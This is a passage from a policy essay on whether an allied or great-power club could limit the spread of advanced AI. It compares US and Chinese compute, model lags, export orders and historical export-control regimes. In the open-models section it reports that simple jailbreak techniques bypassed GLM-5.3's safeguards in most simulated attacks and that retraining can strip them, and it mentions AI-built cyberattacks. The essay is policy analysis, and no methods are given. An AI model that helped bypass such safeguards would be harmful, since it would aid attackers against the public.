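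Colossus 2 alone thus has more than twice the computing power of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. But several developers share it, including Anthropic and SpaceX's own AI business, so no single American company has 14 times as much computing power to train with as a Chinese rival. China can also spread its chips over many sites, and Cottier and Bye think two other sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The figures still leave little doubt that China is short of computing power, and the United States and its allies control most of what it lacks.

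### How far behind the open models are

A shortage of chips matters to a club only if it leads to worse models. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

More recently, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) confirms, using Anthropic's own tests, that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks. That puts the lag at about five months.

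Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making Z.ai's models look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat leading American models on one test of finding software flaws but did worse on other security and coding tests. Five months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag in one dangerous ability, but probably too short for AI in general. It is also the lag behind a model that American companies had already improved on.

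Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to trusted partners before publishing the weights. An analyst quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The delay was short, and the model was openly available by mid-September. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can also retrain it to remove the safeguards altogether.

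### American companies as customers

Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models, even though the United States leads the field. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a joint report on these companies (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their three examples were the rental site Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for a model.

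In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room to customise. They compared the models' growing use to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. An AI model would be harder to trace than that equipment, since a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

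Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen concede that much of it is hard to track. But if Airbnb, which can buy any American model, finds a Chinese one good enough, a company in Nigeria or Vietnam probably will too. This supports the sceptics, because an allied club cannot offer access to AI as a reward if a rival gives away something nearly as good. The club can still offer chips to run the models.

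The chairmen also argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 is about five months behind, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. Their account of South Korea is more worrying. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of the country's largest financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attackers got past the institutions' defences without needing the world's most capable model.

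### The dispute over copied outputs

One explanation for the short lag is that Chinese developers learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. This can produce a smaller, cheaper model with much of the original's ability, but it may lack the safeguards. The chairmen complained about this when they opened their investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

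Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling someone else's against the owner's terms is disputed. The chairmen's report says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models, and it attributes "much" of China's apparent progress to this. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February 2026. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which it attributed roughly 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

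Those numbers are evidence of large-scale copying, but they don't measure how much of the progress came from it. By Anthropic's own count, DeepSeek copied about a ninetieth as much as MiniMax, and few people would call DeepSeek the weaker developer. American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, because they trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing without asking.

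If distillation accounts for most of Chinese developers' progress, American companies could lengthen their lead by policing accounts more strictly, and Chinese developers could never overtake them by copying alone. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, stricter policing will change little. In either case, each answer a company sells from a closed model gives outsiders a little material for training their own.

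### Attempts to hold a model back

The owner of a closed model can control who uses it because nobody else has the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic, a private company, practised non-proliferation by giving Mythos Preview only to organisations that it alone selected and that could use the model to repair their software. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical programs.

The Diffusion Framework would have required licences to export the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time,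 and some of its own employees were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Mythos was still limited to trusted American organisations in early July. The order lasted 18 days and showed that a government can deny foreigners a closed model almost immediately, but that it has to cut off its own citizens too, at least until companies can verify who their users are.

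China has considered its own controls. Commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to a July Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). They also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 two months later.

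Part of the motive was Chinese officials' fear that Washington might use Mythos against them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. Withholding the model thus gave China another reason to build one, just as withholding chips gave Huawei a captive market.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing's decision about them matters more than Washington's. A club of American allies can restrict chips without China because its members make them, but it cannot restrict models that way. Any club that wants to keep dangerous models from criminals needs China as a member, which is an argument for the great-power version.

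### Delay and denial

A club may try to deny outsiders a technology permanently or only to delay when they get it. The nuclear regime has come close to denial for most of the world, since only nine states have the bomb eight decades after Hiroshima. The evidence on AI models shows no comparable denial. An AI club could instead gain a lead of some months, and the value of that lead depends on how fast the technology improves.

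If capability doubles every $T$ months and the leader is $L$ months ahead, then at any moment the leader's best system is better by a factor of

$R = 2^{L/T}$

Capability has no agreed unit, so computing power has to stand in for it. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measured the total capacity of all the AI chips in the world. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) measured the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. The two rates give somewhat different values for the same lead.

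| Lead | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 6.3 times |

At the faster rate, a five-month lead gives the leader about 60% more capability, which is useful in a contest but hardly decisive. If capability instead doubled every three and a half months, the same lead would give it 2.7 times the capability. The case for guarding a short lead therefore gets stronger as AI improves faster, and the sceptics' exception for superintelligence could matter here.

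The formula also works in reverse. With a doubling time of seven months, the 14-fold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger corresponds to a lead of almost 27 months:

$7 \times \log_2 14 \approx 26.7$

Yet the models are only five to seven months apart. Some of this discrepancy is an artefact, since nobody trains a single model on the whole of Colossus 2. The rest must come from published research, better algorithms, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips. The gap in chips may also not have had time to show, because developers trained 2026's models partly on older hardware.

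For a dangerous ability, the date outsiders get it matters more than the ratio between leader and outsider. An outsider five months behind gets every ability five months after the leader, however fast the leader is moving. Suppose software companies need a year to fix the flaws that a model like Mythos can find. A five-month head start leaves them exposed for seven months instead of twelve. If they do nothing during the head start, they are exposed for the full twelve.

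Delay therefore suits the allied club better than the great-power club. An alliance that wants to stay ahead of China can do so by continually renewing its lead, even though China eventually gets everything the alliance has today. A great-power club that wants to keep hacking tools or pathogen designs from terrorists only postpones the danger, because a year-old model can still do as much damage as it could when it was new.

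### What would settle it

The clearest test will be whether Chinese models fall further behind. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. If chips matter as much as Belfield thinks, the best Chinese models should be a year or more behind by then. If they are still only five to seven months behind after two more years of chip scarcity, Horowitz and Kahn will have been right that chips are not an ingredient like plutonium. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would also support their view. If a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine produced chips in large numbers, that would end the argument about ASML.

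Researchers could test the effect of distillation by comparing two models trained with the same chips and public data, only one of which also receives a rival's outputs. A chip registry with random audits would help measure how many chips are smuggled, which is now a guess that spans more than a factor of ten. Belfield wants the registry for enforcement, but it would be worth having for the measurement alone.

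Recording which models attackers use could show whether a lead protects anyone. If most serious attacks involve models well behind the frontier, as the South Korean case suggests, then guarding the best model does little to protect the public, even if it benefits the country that owns it. If the worst attacks begin only when an open model reaches a new level of capability, then each month of delay is worth the effort, and companies should decide in advance how they will use the time.

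## Will the excluded states accept the bargain?

A club that can only delay the spread of AI needs some outsiders to hold back by choice. The NPT won that cooperation from nearly every state, partly by offering civilian technology in return. Most plans for AI include a similar exchange.

### What a state weighs before it joins

A state deciding whether to join can compare two sums. Joining gives it access to the benefits of the technology, $B$, and perhaps a guarantee of protection, $G$, but it has to bear the cost of inspection, $I$. Going alone has an expected value, $V$, from which the state must subtract the penalties for staying out, $S$. It joins if

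$B + G - I > V - S$

Take an imaginary country that could try to build a nuclear weapon, with invented figures in billions of dollars a year. Civilian technology is worth 5 to it, an ally's protection is worth 10 and inspection costs it 2, so joining is worth 13. A weapon would be worth 40, but the programme costs 6 and has only an even chance of success:

$0.5 \times 40 - 6 = 14$

Sanctions would lower the value of going alone by another 6, to 8, so the country joins. If its ally then withdraws the guarantee, joining is worth only 3 and the country stays out. A country without a protector also has more use for a weapon. If losing its ally raises the weapon's value from 40 to 60, the advantage of staying out grows much larger.

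| Invented figures | With a guarantee | Guarantee removed | Guarantee removed, weapon worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits plus protection, minus inspection | 5 + 10 − 2 = 13 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Going alone, minus penalties | 14 − 6 = 8 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| Decision | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |

In the last case, suppliers would have to quadruple the benefits or raise the sanctions from 6 to 21 just to make the country indifferent. This fits the different outcomes in South Korea, which risked losing an American security guarantee, and India, which didn't have one.

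Going alone in AI can be far cheaper than a weapons programme, because a government can download an open-weight model. The club's offer is worth only the difference in value between its model and the free one. If the best American model is worth 10 to a country and a free Chinese model is worth 8, $B$ is 2, and in this example the burden of inspection is just as large.

That difference may be small for ordinary uses, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese AI might become the default in much of the developing world. It cited DeepSeek's app, which had quickly become the most downloaded in 140 markets. Downloads of a free app are weak evidence of what governments will build on, but governments also have reason to prefer a lower price.

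### Penalties in a climate club

A club that has little to offer can still penalise states that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus set out the best-known model in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country prefers to let others do the cutting. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group.

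Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, each of which joined only if that left it better off given what the others did. Without a tariff on non-members, no club was stable unless it did very little. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff failed to do so.

In Nordhaus's model, members also gain from the tariff itself, because it shifts the terms of trade in their favour, so they have little reason to stop charging it. Export controls lack this advantage, because a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, whereas China has already used its control of critical mineral supplies to retaliate against American tariffs.

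A more basic reason that Nordhaus's climate club model only partly applies is that a climate club is meant to include every state on the same terms. The NPT is also meant to include every state, but it reserves nuclear weapons for a fixed group of five. An allied club is meant to keep its main rival out. In a climate club, Brazil would adopt the same carbon price as France, whereas under the NPT it forgoes a weapon that France keeps. For states outside the five, one drawback of joining the NPT is therefore accepting a lower status, which Nordhaus's model does not include.

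### "Nuclear apartheid"

After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in Foreign Affairs. Singh argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had split the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that decades of restraint had brought India no security. If deterrence worked for the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

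The argument is hard for a nuclear power to answer without giving up its own weapons, but it would justify a bomb for Iran as readily as one for India. India has been more comfortable with exclusive arrangements when it was included. It accepted the exemption that nuclear suppliers gave it in 2008, and in November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. Giving some states a better place in the club can therefore settle their complaint.

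Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mainly developing countries, accept the NPT's ban on their building nuclear weapons but object to restrictions on trade in civilian nuclear technology. They insist on their right to this technology under Article IV, which they take to include enrichment. The movement has protested for decades against "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries".

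China took that complaint to the UN. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, and it passed further versions in 2022 and 2024. More than 50 states, chiefly the United States and its allies, voted against the first resolution, which they saw as an attack on export controls. They had reason to suspect China's motives, since China is a nuclear-weapon state and a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and is also the main target of Western controls on chips, but the developing countries' complaint is still sincere.

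### Consent and pressure

Despite these objections, nearly every state joined the NPT, and only North Korea has left. In 1995 the non-nuclear members could have insisted on a short extension and bargained again at the next deadline, but they agreed to make the treaty permanent without a vote. South Africa, which had recently ended apartheid, helped broker a set of principles on disarmament that accompanied the extension.

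The benefits explain some of this. In a 2023 CyberScoop article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Robichaud explained why most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA: "They're in it for the carrots." They go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna for help with everything from radiotherapy to nuclear power plants.

The United States also threatened South Korea and Taiwan when they worked towards a bomb, and it lobbied hard for the treaty's permanent extension. But such pressure probably does not explain why Uruguay or Botswana joined. Most states seem to have consented, while pressure mattered in the few that had both the means and the wish to build a weapon.

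However, states' consent has had limits. Brazil long denounced the NPT as discriminatory before joining in 1998, and it still has not accepted the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Dissatisfied states rarely leave the NPT, but they can block attempts to strengthen it, and many of them later wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

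The NPT's success is also weaker evidence about AI than its membership suggests. Most governments gave up little by signing because they had never wanted a bomb, but nearly every government wants AI for its economy, public services and armed forces. Robichaud also noted in 2023 that the IAEA helps poor countries build an expensive industry they might otherwise go without, while it was not clear that they would need an agency to get AI when companies were eager to sell it.

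### China's rival organisation

Countries that dislike the American terms now have another organisation to join. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. A month later WAICO had 38 members, and *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the organisation's doctrine as "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country may choose its own path in technology.

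WAICO is meant to spread AI, and its declared aims do not require members to deny it to anyone. Prokerala's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) lists what President Xi promised developing countries: 5,000 places on AI training courses, centres for applying AI with bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather system for 30 countries. The list does not include advanced chips, which China has few of to spare.

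Chinese officials contrast this openness with American practice. In September the US embassy in Panama presented the cargo verification system planned under Pax Silica. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded that "exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations" hold back the developing world, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). Two days earlier Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, had opened a workshop in Beijing for representatives of 37 countries. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that he warned there that conflict would follow if "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolised AI.

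The words are close to what non-aligned governments have been saying about nuclear exports since the 1970s, and China gives up little by using them while it is behind. Its commitment to them will be better tested if Chinese companies take the lead. Beijing has already considered limiting foreign access to its best models, and WAICO's members would probably have little recourse if it did.

WAICO is also not yet fully running. China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement when its legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

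### Kazakhstan and the American letter

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar explains that the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules.

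Kazakhstan's AI programme relies on American technology. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the government was waiting for an American export licence. Its main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. Kazakhstan also plans a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 advanced chips, to be built with an American developer. China supplies other parts of the system. Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals in return, which gives it more room to bargain than most countries its size.

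American officials did not like the arrangement. In August 2026 Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It warned that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". According to Reuters, officials hoped to deny China the resources it needs for the most advanced AI.

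Reuters could not find out when the letter would go out, or whether officials would change it first. If Washington had sent it by 22 October, it had not yet persuaded Kazakhstan, which Bitabar described that day as still the only country in both groups. Kazakhstan was also not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November. A government that accepts the bargain may still have to defend it at home. Within a day of the signing, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) described mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

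The threat in the letter is fairly weak. Pax Silica gives its members shared investment opportunities, but Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results and no finished partnerships with private companies. Kazakhstan would lose little if it were excluded. Without American export licences it would lose most of its AI programme, but according to Reuters the letter threatened only exclusion from the coalition. Cutting off the chips would also push Kazakhstan, and its minerals, towards China.

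The demand for loyalty also raises doubts about the government making it, and outsiders that fear dependence will place less value on anything a supplier can take back. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica a good idea but asks why a government would bet on President Trump's policies when they "might not have staying power". Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, has dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In the same article, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicts that calls for sovereignty will lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

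### What a club could offer, and take back

The simplest benefit is access to models that stay on a supplier's computers. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told CyberScoop in 2023 that countries in a control regime could use very capable models for scientific discovery, "just not to make biological weapons". The US government now promotes "export packages" of chips, models, cybersecurity and applications, according to the South China Morning Post. The closest equivalent to a security guarantee that an AI club could offer is early use of models that find software flaws, so that members could repair their systems before attackers had similar models.

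But the supplier can end this access in a day, as customers in allied countries found in June 2026, when the American order to Anthropic cut them off from its newest models. A hospital or bank that had come to depend on a model would remember even a short interruption. A government that thinks access has an even chance of lasting should count only half its value when deciding whether to join.

Chips sold under conditions are harder to take back, because a seller can refuse the next order but cannot easily switch off chips that a buyer already owns, which stay useful for some years. But the conditions can change between orders. After scrapping the Biden administration's three tiers, the Trump administration drafted another rule on chip exports and then withdrew that too, according to Freifeld's *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*. Belfield's idea of chips that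 stop working without signed permission would make smuggling less useful, but it would also let a supplier shut down an honest customer. A cautious buyer should therefore pay less for chips that a club can control more securely.

| Benefit | Who can withdraw it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Models on a supplier's computers | The company or its government, within a day | Only the work already done |
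| Chips under licence | The exporting government, at the next order | The delivered chips, unless they need continuing permission |
| Open-weight models | Nobody | The model, but perhaps no later versions |
| Certification with access to chips | The certifying agency, or any member that holds a chokepoint | The delivered chips |

An open-weight model is the only one of these benefits that can't be withdrawn, so a non-proliferation club can hardly offer a model that is dangerous. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that closing off open-weight models without a supervised alternative would drive users to offshore providers and unmonitored software. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those have the processors AI needs. Most other countries must rent from abroad or run small free models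 on ordinary machines.

Gomes would keep weights open but put safeguards in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body like the IAEA to oversee them. This answers part of the discrimination objection, since everyone could have the models. But older chips lack these features, and small models run on consumer machines, so the safeguards would not cover many of the users Gomes worries about, at least until they replaced their equipment.

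### An open door

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a different exchange. An international agency would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking whether each jurisdiction regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods or their supply chains used AI. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions inputs such as advanced chips. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well states supervise their airlines.

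This scheme resembles Nordhaus's climate club more than the NPT. Any state can qualify, the standards are the same for all, and the penalties are meant to get outsiders to join. Inspection is also easier for a state to accept, because auditors mainly examine its regulator rather than its companies. States would still be unequal in military AI, because the scheme does not cover it and the leading powers could keep whatever their armed forces develop.

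The import ban is the weakest part. Almost any factory may soon use AI somewhere in design or production, and a customs officer cannot tell from a product whether AI helped make it. Strict enforcement would turn the ban into an embargo on most trade with uncertified countries, which is far harsher than a tariff of a few per cent and would hurt members too. Members might then certify a large trading partner regardless of the quality of its regulator. Refusing to supply chips is easier to enforce, but it works only if the countries that make them respect the agency's decisions, including a decision to certify a rival.

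Certification would still make withdrawal less arbitrary, because an agency would have to apply published standards and explain a refusal. Nuclear suppliers tried to solve the same problem for reactor fuel. The IAEA keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large reactor, for states that comply with safeguards but have lost their supply for political reasons. An AI agency could keep a reserve of computing power for certified states in the same position. But uranium keeps for decades, while AI chips go out of date in a few years, so the countries that supplied the reserve would have to keep renewing it and could let it lapse whenever they chose.

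## Will the members keep their own rules?

A country that relies on a club for chips or reactor fuel has to trust its suppliers to keep selling, and the suppliers have to trust one another to keep refusing other buyers. Each member bears the full loss from the sales it refuses, while all members benefit when a dangerous buyer can't get the technology. A member therefore does best if it sells while the others refuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues list free-riding and cheating among the incentives that any plan for governing AI must address.

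Companies feel this temptation more than governments do. A chip-maker's shareholders get the revenue from a sale, but they share the loss of security with millions of other people. A company that refuses a sale may also lose the customer for good, because engineers who have learned to use a competitor's product have little reason to switch back.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose countries A and B are the only makers of an advanced chip, and a third country wants it for its armed forces. A and B each gain 8 a year in security if the buyer goes without. Sales are worth 10 a year to a single seller, or 5 each if both sell. One seller can supply all the chips the buyer wants, so both countries lose the security gain if either one sells.

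| Invented payoffs | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A sells | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Member A does better by selling, whether or not member B sells. A gets 10 instead of 8 if B withholds, and 5 instead of 0 if B sells. B reasons the same way, so both sell and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

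Repetition can change the result. Suppose each country withholds until the other sells, after which both sell every year. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives next year's payoff compared with this year's. A government that breaks ranks gets 10 once and then 5 a year, so restraint pays if

$\frac{8}{1-\delta} \ge 10 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}$, which means $\delta \ge 0.4$

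Most governments are probably that patient. But the calculation assumes that the other supplier discovers the sale within a year. If discovery takes $k$ years, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.4$, so a three-year delay requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.74. Restraint is also harder to sustain if the buyer will soon make its own chips, because fewer years of security are left to protect.

A dominant member can punish anyone who sells. If A fines B 3 for selling, B gets only 7 by selling alone, so it prefers to withhold as long as it trusts A to do the same. A fine of more than 5 makes B withhold even if it expects A to sell. But B, the weaker ally, may have no way to fine A. A can then sell and collect 10 while B, afraid of the fine, withholds and gets nothing, even though the policy no longer protects anyone.

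### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its Western European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to export a listed item to the bloc had to ask for an exception, and any other member could veto it.

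The United States could also punish its allies. A 1951 law required it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents regularly waived the penalty. When Britain dropped the stricter controls on trade with China in 1957, other members followed and the United States tolerated it. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States itself asked for more exceptions than any other member.

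The worst known breach took place between 1982 and 1984, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping submarine propellers and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model, so no other member had a chance to veto the sale. An employee of a trading company that worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985, about three years after the first machines left Japan, but Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong.

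After the sales became public in 1987, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and tightened its export law. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. A Norwegian police inquiry then concluded that companies in several other member countries had made similar sales, which suggests that CoCom's members had overlooked a good deal of cheating.

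Restricting exports was also expensive. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. CoCom's members accepted such losses while they feared the Soviet Union. They dissolved the group in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

The Wassenaar Arrangement took over in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale. A member that approves the export of a sensitive item that another refused in the past three years only has to notify the others within 60 days. In the game's terms, the arrangement provides some monitoring but no penalty. Wasil and colleagues note that other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the lists.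 The old controls remain in place, but members increasingly have to use national rules to control new technologies.

### Reactors, missiles and chemicals

After India's 1974 test, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build a bomb, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. The London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not immediately restrain exporters. In June 1975, during the talks, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

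The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting after it published its guidelines in 1978. It met again in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq were learning how much the country had bought from Western companies. The next year the members made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply and added a list of dual-use goods.

Some members have broken these rules without serious consequences. In 2000 Russia agreed to fuel India's reactors at Tarapur, although nearly all the other members thought the sale violated the guidelines. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its plants. China argued that an older contract covered the new reactors. The group did not punish either country.

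Every member approved the largest exception. In September 2008 the United States asked the group, which then had 45 members, to exempt India from the condition on safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted stricter terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb, but gave way after heavy American lobbying. India had promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and to continue its moratorium on testing.

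Supporters could say the exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection than decades of refusal had. Critics answered that India had outlasted a rule suppliers had made largely because of it, so others might try to do the same. Commerce clearly mattered too. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September, ten days before the United States signed its own. India has since tried to join the group, but China has opposed it, and India is still not one of the 48 participants.

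Seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its 35 members now adopt rules by consensus and issue their own licences. They promise a "strong presumption" against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. An early target was the Condor II, a missile with a range of about 1,000 km that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with help from European companies. The regime made parts harder to buy, and the United States pressured the governments involved. Argentina, which was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, cancelled its part of the project in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) concludes from several such cases that supply controls delayed many programmes but were seldom enough to stop a determined government.

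The missile regime was less successful with drones. China, which is not a member, began selling armed drones to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Iraq. These sales reduced the benefit of restraint, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing the market. The United States, the regime's strongest member, proposed looser rules for slower drones but could not get a consensus. In July 2020 it reinterpreted the existing rules without the other members' consent and decided to review drones that fly below 800 km an hour under the regime's more lenient category. In September 2025 it went further and began to treat large drones more like aircraft than missiles.

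The Australia Group began in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The group now has 42 countries and the EU as members and works by consensus. A member that wants to approve a sale another member has refused is supposed to consult that member first. This is stricter than the Wassenaar rule, because the consultation comes before the sale. But the rule does not help if no member has refused the sale. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany licensed the export to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that could have been used to make sarin. German officials said they had no sign that Syria had used them for weapons.

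| Group | Members | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 at the end | Any member could veto a listed export | Long embargo, with many exceptions and some serious cheating |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including Russia | Consensus on lists; each state licenses | Broad lists, but disputes over updates |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48, including Russia and China | Consensus on guidelines; each state licenses | Stricter since 1992; exemption for India and disputed sales |
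| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35, including Russia | Consensus on rules; each state licenses | Helped stop the Condor II; looser American practice on drones |
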